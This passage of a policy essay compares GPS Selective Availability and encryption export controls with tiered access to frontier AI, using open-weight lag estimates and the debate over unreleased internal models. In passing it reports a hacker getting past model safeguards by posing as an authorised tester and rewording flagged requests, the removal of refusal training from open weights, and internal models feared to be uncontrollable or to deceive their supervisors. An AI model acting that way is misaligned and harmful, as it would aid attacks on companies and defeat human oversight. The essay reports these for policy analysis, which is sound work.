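### What the $1.4 trillion estimate measures

Writers on GPS often quote an estimate that it has produced $1.4 trillion in economic benefits. The estimate comes from a 2019 study sponsored by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and covers private-sector benefits in the United States from 1984 to 2017. Porteous and Kaplan cite it while describing how the market grew after SA ended, so readers can easily mistake it for the value of ending SA.

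The study estimated the value of GPS as a whole, over a period that included more than 15 years before May 2000. About 90% of the benefits came in the 2010s, when smartphones and other new technology were spreading. To value the decision to end Selective Availability, an economist would have to compare accurate GPS with degraded GPS plus the corrections users could have added.

Many benefits would have survived if SA had stayed on. The most valuable part of GPS is probably its precise timing, which telephone and financial networks use. At the press briefing on 1 May 2000, when SA was still on, a Transportation Department official said that anyone who made a phone call or used a cash machine was already benefiting from GPS. Turning SA off improved the timing but did not create those uses. The study also describes its total as a rough order of magnitude and leaves out aviation.

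*Valuing Diffuse Global Public Goods from Satellite Constellations* (Ricanati, 2025) shows that the effect of SA alone is hard to estimate. Ricanati studied delays that arose during about 11 million domestic US flights in 1999 and 2000. He compared the change in delays after 2 May 2000 with the change after the same date in 1999, which should remove ordinary seasonal effects. He found that flights in 2000 saved an average of 37 seconds (0.617 minutes) after SA ended.

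Ricanati valued passengers' time at $28.60 an hour and estimated a total benefit of $268 million in the first year. Applying the average saving to some 620 million passengers gives only about $180 million, so the published total presumably uses the larger savings he found for particular groups of flights.

The saving also looks too large for its supposed cause. Ricanati suggests that pilots followed their flight plans more accurately, but an airliner at 800 kilometres an hour covers about 8 kilometres in 37 seconds. A position reading less than 100 metres more accurate could hardly shorten the flight by that much. Other changes between 1999 and 2000 may explain some or all of the difference, since Ricanati had no comparison group of flights in 2000 unaffected by SA.

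There is no reliable estimate of the total benefit of ending SA, but the government didn't need one to make the decision, because by 2000 its defence secretary had found almost no benefit in keeping SA. A rough estimate of the benefit of lifting a restriction is enough when the restriction does little good, but deciding whether to lift one that still protects people would require a more careful estimate.

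### A checklist for ending a tier

A government should settle four things when it introduces a lower tier, before people come to rely on the restriction and pressure it over the terms.

1. **A deadline.** The restriction should lapse on a fixed date unless a named official renews it and publishes the reasons. Clinton's directive set a limit of ten years but only as an intention, and required no annual decision for the first four. For a technology that users can correct or replace within a few years, the first review should come after a year or two. An earlier review should follow automatically if the government suspends the restriction for its own benefit, as it did in the Gulf War.

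2. **A funded replacement.** If the threat is real, somebody needs a budget and a date for a better defence, and a test that shows when it is ready. The Defense Department had such a test for jamming, and ended SA within three months of passing it. But the government should first check that the old restriction still protects something. If the National Research Council was right about SA in 1995, waiting five years for the replacement gained very little. The check should also cover the replacement's side effects, such as an incentive to leave civilian signals easy to jam.

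3. **An owner for the decision.** One person must have the authority to end the policy and must see its full cost. The Defense Department operated SA, while the Transportation Department and civilian users paid for much of the damage. The joint board of 1996 gave both departments a voice, and the President made the final decision. An owner who answers only for security will tend to keep a restriction that costs the department nothing.

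4. **Proof that the feature is gone.** Anyone with a receiver at a known position could confirm in May 2000 that the error had stopped, but not that the government was unable to restart it. Users needed a public commitment to build satellites without SA, and waited more than seven years for it. Encryption had the opposite problem: the government stopped requiring weak keys in 2000, but software still accepted them 15 years later. The plan should therefore say who will remove the feature from existing products, who will pay, and how outsiders can check the result.

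## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

Selective Availability degraded civilian GPS signals for ten years. A similar restriction on a leading AI model would probably stop working against adversaries within two to ten months, because models that anyone can download catch up that quickly. This difference limits what policymakers can learn from GPS and encryption. But a few months can still be valuable if somebody uses them to fix the systems that the new model could be used to attack.

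### The argument from GPS

Porteous and Kaplan get from the history of SA to a recommendation for AI in four steps:

1. SA was a useful interim measure, which lasted for the years it took to develop other protections.
2. It decayed for technical reasons that its designers could have discovered in advance.
3. Once the armed forces could deny GPS in one area, they no longer needed a worldwide restriction.
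4. AI policy should therefore move, in the long run, from general limits to targeted denial. Providers would check who their customers are, refuse identified bad actors and monitor use.

The first step is doubtful. The National Research Council thought SA was already ineffective by 1995, and in a joint summary with the National Academy of Public Administration, it blamed SA for making commanders neglect jamming. If that is right, the interim measure delayed the jamming that was to replace it.

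The second step is sound, since engineers had tested differential corrections ten years before Selective Availability began. Porteous and Kaplan see a similar weakness in Anthropic's Fable, which passes some security and biology questions to a weaker model while its full ability stays intact. But a GPS user at a known point could measure the error and subtract it, whereas nobody can calculate Fable's answer from the weaker model's. To get a full-strength answer, the user has to trick the safeguards or find another supplier, and the provider can block a trick once it notices.

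The move from jamming to refusing identified users is the weakest part of the argument. A jammer denies the signal to everyone in an area, and its operator doesn't need to know who they are. Refusing particular customers is more like giving out keys to the encrypted military GPS signal. Porteous and Kaplan note that this encryption held up much better than SA, which supports their recommendation better than jamming does.

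In "Pacing the Frontier", a letter of July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees asked for tools to pace automated AI development. The letter is about how fast companies build models, whereas targeted denial, such as GPS Selective Availability (SA), is about who can use a finished system. The history of SA is therefore poor evidence for or against the letter.

A recent crime suggests that identity checks could help. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions they flagged ten violations, and he got past each one by rewording his request. A provider that had asked for proof of authorisation might have stopped him. But Uren adds that the hacker could now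 do the same work with Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own computer, where no provider can make such a check.

### The argument from encryption

Some writers draw a more pessimistic lesson from the 1990s. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* compares today's models with PGP, an encryption program that the US government tried for years to keep inside the country, without success. It concludes that export controls cannot work on mathematics when researchers publish their findings and competitors can build the same thing. Uren likewise calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

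The comparison with PGP leaves out the National Research Council's finding that encryption controls had somewhat slowed the spread of encryption. A delay may be all that an AI policy needs. A frontier model is also much harder to rebuild than an encryption program. A competent programmer with an ordinary computer could write encryption software from a published description, but DeepSeek needed about 2,000 advanced chips to train its V3 model.

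Even a finished model can be too big for most people to run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips. On a general capability index, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

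Companies host open-weight models and charge by the request, so attackers can use these models without buying the hardware to run them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one run of a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A hosting company could check its customers' identities, but attackers with their own hardware would avoid the check.

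GPS is a useful precedent for hosted AI models, because users depend on a live service that the operator can change or withdraw. For open-weight models, the closer precedent is encryption software, since every copy keeps working. According to AISI, users with the weights can also often reverse a model's training to refuse harmful requests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers repeated their requests.

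The developer of an open-weight model can therefore restrict it effectively only before release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and used the time to test and strengthen safeguards.

### How long a restriction on AI lasts

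The United States owned every GPS satellite, but many developers can build powerful AI. By Porteous and Kaplan's count, perhaps only a few laboratories compete to have the very best model, and more than a dozen are not far behind. A restriction on one model stops denying the capability when the restricted user can get an equivalent from anyone else:

useful life = release date of the first available equivalent − start date of the restriction

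If the government restricts only one American company, the first equivalent model will probably come from another. If it restricts all of them, how long the restriction works depends mostly on how soon Chinese open-weight models catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026).

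*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. It compares the date each open-weight model's weights became public with the release date of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a general index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model it matched, Anthropic's Fable 5.1. By 3 December, Fable 5.1's score was 93 days old, which gives the often-quoted lag of about three months.

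The 64-day figure matters more than the 93-day figure to someone designing a restriction. If the government had restricted everything at Fable 5.1's level from its launch, a substitute would have been available 64 days later. The 93-day figure measures how far behind open-weight users are now, and it grows every day until a better open-weight model appears.

Hacking ability may take longer to spread. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag behind closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's July estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

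It isn't certain that hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability, and tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, suggest the opposite. In those tests, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity.

The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so public scores probably make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are.

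The table compares these estimates with SA, which was on for about 122 months.

| Estimate of the lag | Useful life of a restriction that starts at launch | How many times longer SA lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at release (Raschka) | 2.1 months | 58 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3.1 months | 40 |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months | About 19 |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | About 14 |

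Selective Availability was useful for less time than it was officially in force. Even if its useful life ended in 1995, when the National Research Council judged the policy ineffective, it was more than nine times as long as Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity.

A tiered-access policy can continue even if each restriction is useful for only a few months. GPS offered roughly the same two levels of accuracy for a decade, but AI developers keep releasing better models. If a government holds back each new model from the public for three months, trusted users will always be three months ahead. A fixed capability threshold would go out of date, as the computer limits of the 1990s did.

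A lag of the same number of months also covers more progress than it used to. In *On Kimi K3*, published in July 2026, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and most likely about six. He wrote that this lag was shorter than before, "but the months are denser now".

### What defenders did with the time

A short delay in widening access to a model can have a lasting effect on software security, because flaws repaired during the delay stay repaired and an attacker who later gets an equivalent model cannot exploit them. Selective Availability had no such effect, because withholding GPS accuracy did not make buildings any harder to hit once accurate signals became available.

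But defenders need time to find a flaw, write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic describes the software industry's usual practice as disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that is sooner. The table shows how much of each lag is left for finding flaws if disclosure takes the full 90 days.

| Lag | Days left for finding flaws |
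|---|---|
| 64 days | None; the lag is 26 days too short |
| 93 days | 3 |
| 6 to 7 months | About 93 to 123 |

A delay of six or seven months therefore leaves about three or four months for the search. With a delay of two or three months, defenders would have to repair most flaws much faster than usual practice requires.

The best evidence that defenders used their early access comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Build Fast with AI's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects by late May. Independent security firms checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

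The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been repaired, and criticised Anthropic for not releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results count against this claim, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured.

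His complaint about repairs is more serious, but he made it early. Anthropic published its figures less than two months after the project began, before the usual 90 days had passed for any of the flaws. A count of repairs after six months would be much better evidence. A government that restricts a model to buy time should require trusted users to report how many flaws they find and how many they repair.

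Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw is. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. Now that anyone can download such a model, software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or some of their fixes will help attackers.

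The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can respond. A company can repair software in weeks, but a new vaccine normally takes much longer to develop and distribute. A six-month delay would therefore probably protect people less against a biological weapon than against a cyberattack.

### No counterpart to local jamming

The Pentagon gave up Selective Availability (SA), its deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, after showing that it could jam GPS locally. The AI counterpart to local jamming would be stopping a model running on somebody else's computer, and nobody has established a way to do this.

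Porteous and Kaplan list several lines of research that might lead to more durable controls, including ways to verify what computing power is being used for, trace an action to the model's user, and obtain proof from hardware of what it is running. They complain that this work proceeds on "the budget and timescale of a side project". Even if it succeeds, an attacker could run a downloaded model on older hardware without these features.

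Stronger defences are the nearest substitute for jamming. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk, mainly by improving security across government and business. Better security would help against any model, whoever built it. But unlike a commander, who can decide where to jam, defenders have to protect every system an attacker might choose.

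The timing is also harder than it was for GPS. The Defense Department kept SA until it had successfully tested jamming. A restriction on an AI model will lose its effect within months whether or not the defences are ready, so a government has to pay for them no later than the day it imposes the restriction.

### Weaker models for allies

In the 1990s, foreign buyers got weaker encryption than Americans. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) forecasts something similar for AI. The most powerful models could stay in the United States, while allies got delayed, monitored, limited or revocable versions. Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia would bargain for better models and shorter delays. The article compares this with arms exports, but notes that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, while Washington and the provider can keep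 changing a hosted model.

Events since June 2026 only partly support this forecast. The US order of that month cut off allies along with everyone else, and when Mythos 5 came back, approved American organisations got it before foreign ones. But Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, and in September OpenAI opened its specialised life sciences model to eligible organisations outside the United States.

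Open-weight models also limit how much Washington can restrict allies' access. By Raschka's figures, an ally that had to wait more than about three months for an American model could download an equally capable Chinese one. An ally that would use only American models could turn to Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which was about six months behind the best closed models.

Chicago Policy Review warns that turning to Chinese AI would leave Europe more dependent than it is now. This is less true of downloaded models than of hosted ones, because the Chinese developer cannot withdraw a model once it has been downloaded. But Europe would still need enough computers to run the models, and would depend on Chinese companies for the next version.

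The article proposes an agreed framework before emergency measures become permanent. It would tell allies:

- what determines the level of capability they receive;
- when the United States can restrict their access;
- what protects them against sudden withdrawal.

The framework would set separate rules for hosted models and for transfers of model weights. In return for better access, allies would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit transfers to others. The United States would withdraw access only in an emergency.

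The last promise is hard to make credible. After 2000, GPS users had to rely on assurances that SA would stay off, until the government decided in 2007 to buy satellites without it. But whoever hosts a model will always be able to switch it off. Letting an ally keep a copy of the weights would remove that risk, but the United States could never be sure of getting the copy back, and spies would have another place to steal the weights from. A guaranteed notice period is probably more realistic. The November 2026 rule on rented chips gave data centres 90 days, and the same period would let a hospital or a ministry move to another model.

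### Models kept for internal use

In the most extreme form of tiered access, only the developer's staff can use its strongest model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on a debate about this at both companies. The sources said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Outsiders might get access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

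Developers already reserve some models for internal use. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described it as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to release.

Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it and competitors from training their own models on its answers. Mowshowitz thinks training on Claude's answers clearly helped make Kimi K3 so good, though it was far from the whole explanation. Using a model internally before release can also give defenders more time to fix software flaws. If a company had spent two months looking for flaws with Fable 5.1 before launching it, defenders would have had about four months instead of two before Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up.

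A model can cause harm even if it has no outside users. Mills reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic told her that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's main objection is that companies would use their unreleased models to build even stronger ones. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) argues that a company that cannot control a model well enough to release it should not trust it to develop its successor. Patel considers the problems of safe public release a subset of those a company must solve before taking that step.

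Patel's objection is convincing if the company is holding the model back because it might deceive its supervisors or escape their control. It is weaker if the worry is misuse, because a model that obeys everyone would be dangerous if released to the public but could be fairly safe with a small, honest staff. The employees in Mills' article worried about control, so the objection applies to them.

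Secrecy causes further problems. Brinton argues in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* that the gap between internal and public models makes progress harder for outsiders to see and intensifies the race between companies. Patel expects the gap to grow, because preparing a model for release takes work that doesn't speed up research. He also fears that the leading company could gain too much power. If no outside defender can use the model, only the developer can use the delay before release to fix anything.

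The proposed remedies differ mainly in whether they require release:

| Proposal | Before a new model can help build the next one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's current practice | It waits 14 days, except for safety work |
| Amodei's proposed law | It waits 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend this |
| Patel's amendment | The public has been able to use it for at least 90 days |
| Brinton's rule | The company has released it to the public |

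Patel's version of the rule would let Anthropic use Mythos for research as long as the public had Fable, the same model with more safeguards. It therefore allows tiered access, and forbids only a top tier with no public version below it. It could still tempt a company to release a dangerous model too early, because the company couldn't use the model for its own research until the public had a version.

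A company that followed such a rule alone would be at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial". A 90-day wait is about twice as long, although researchers could keep using older models during it. An American law would impose the same wait on all American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, and if it is close to that limit, there is room for the wait. Raschka's figure of 93 days would leave almost no room, but he compares only public models, and the real lead is presumably longer because companies also have unreleased ones.
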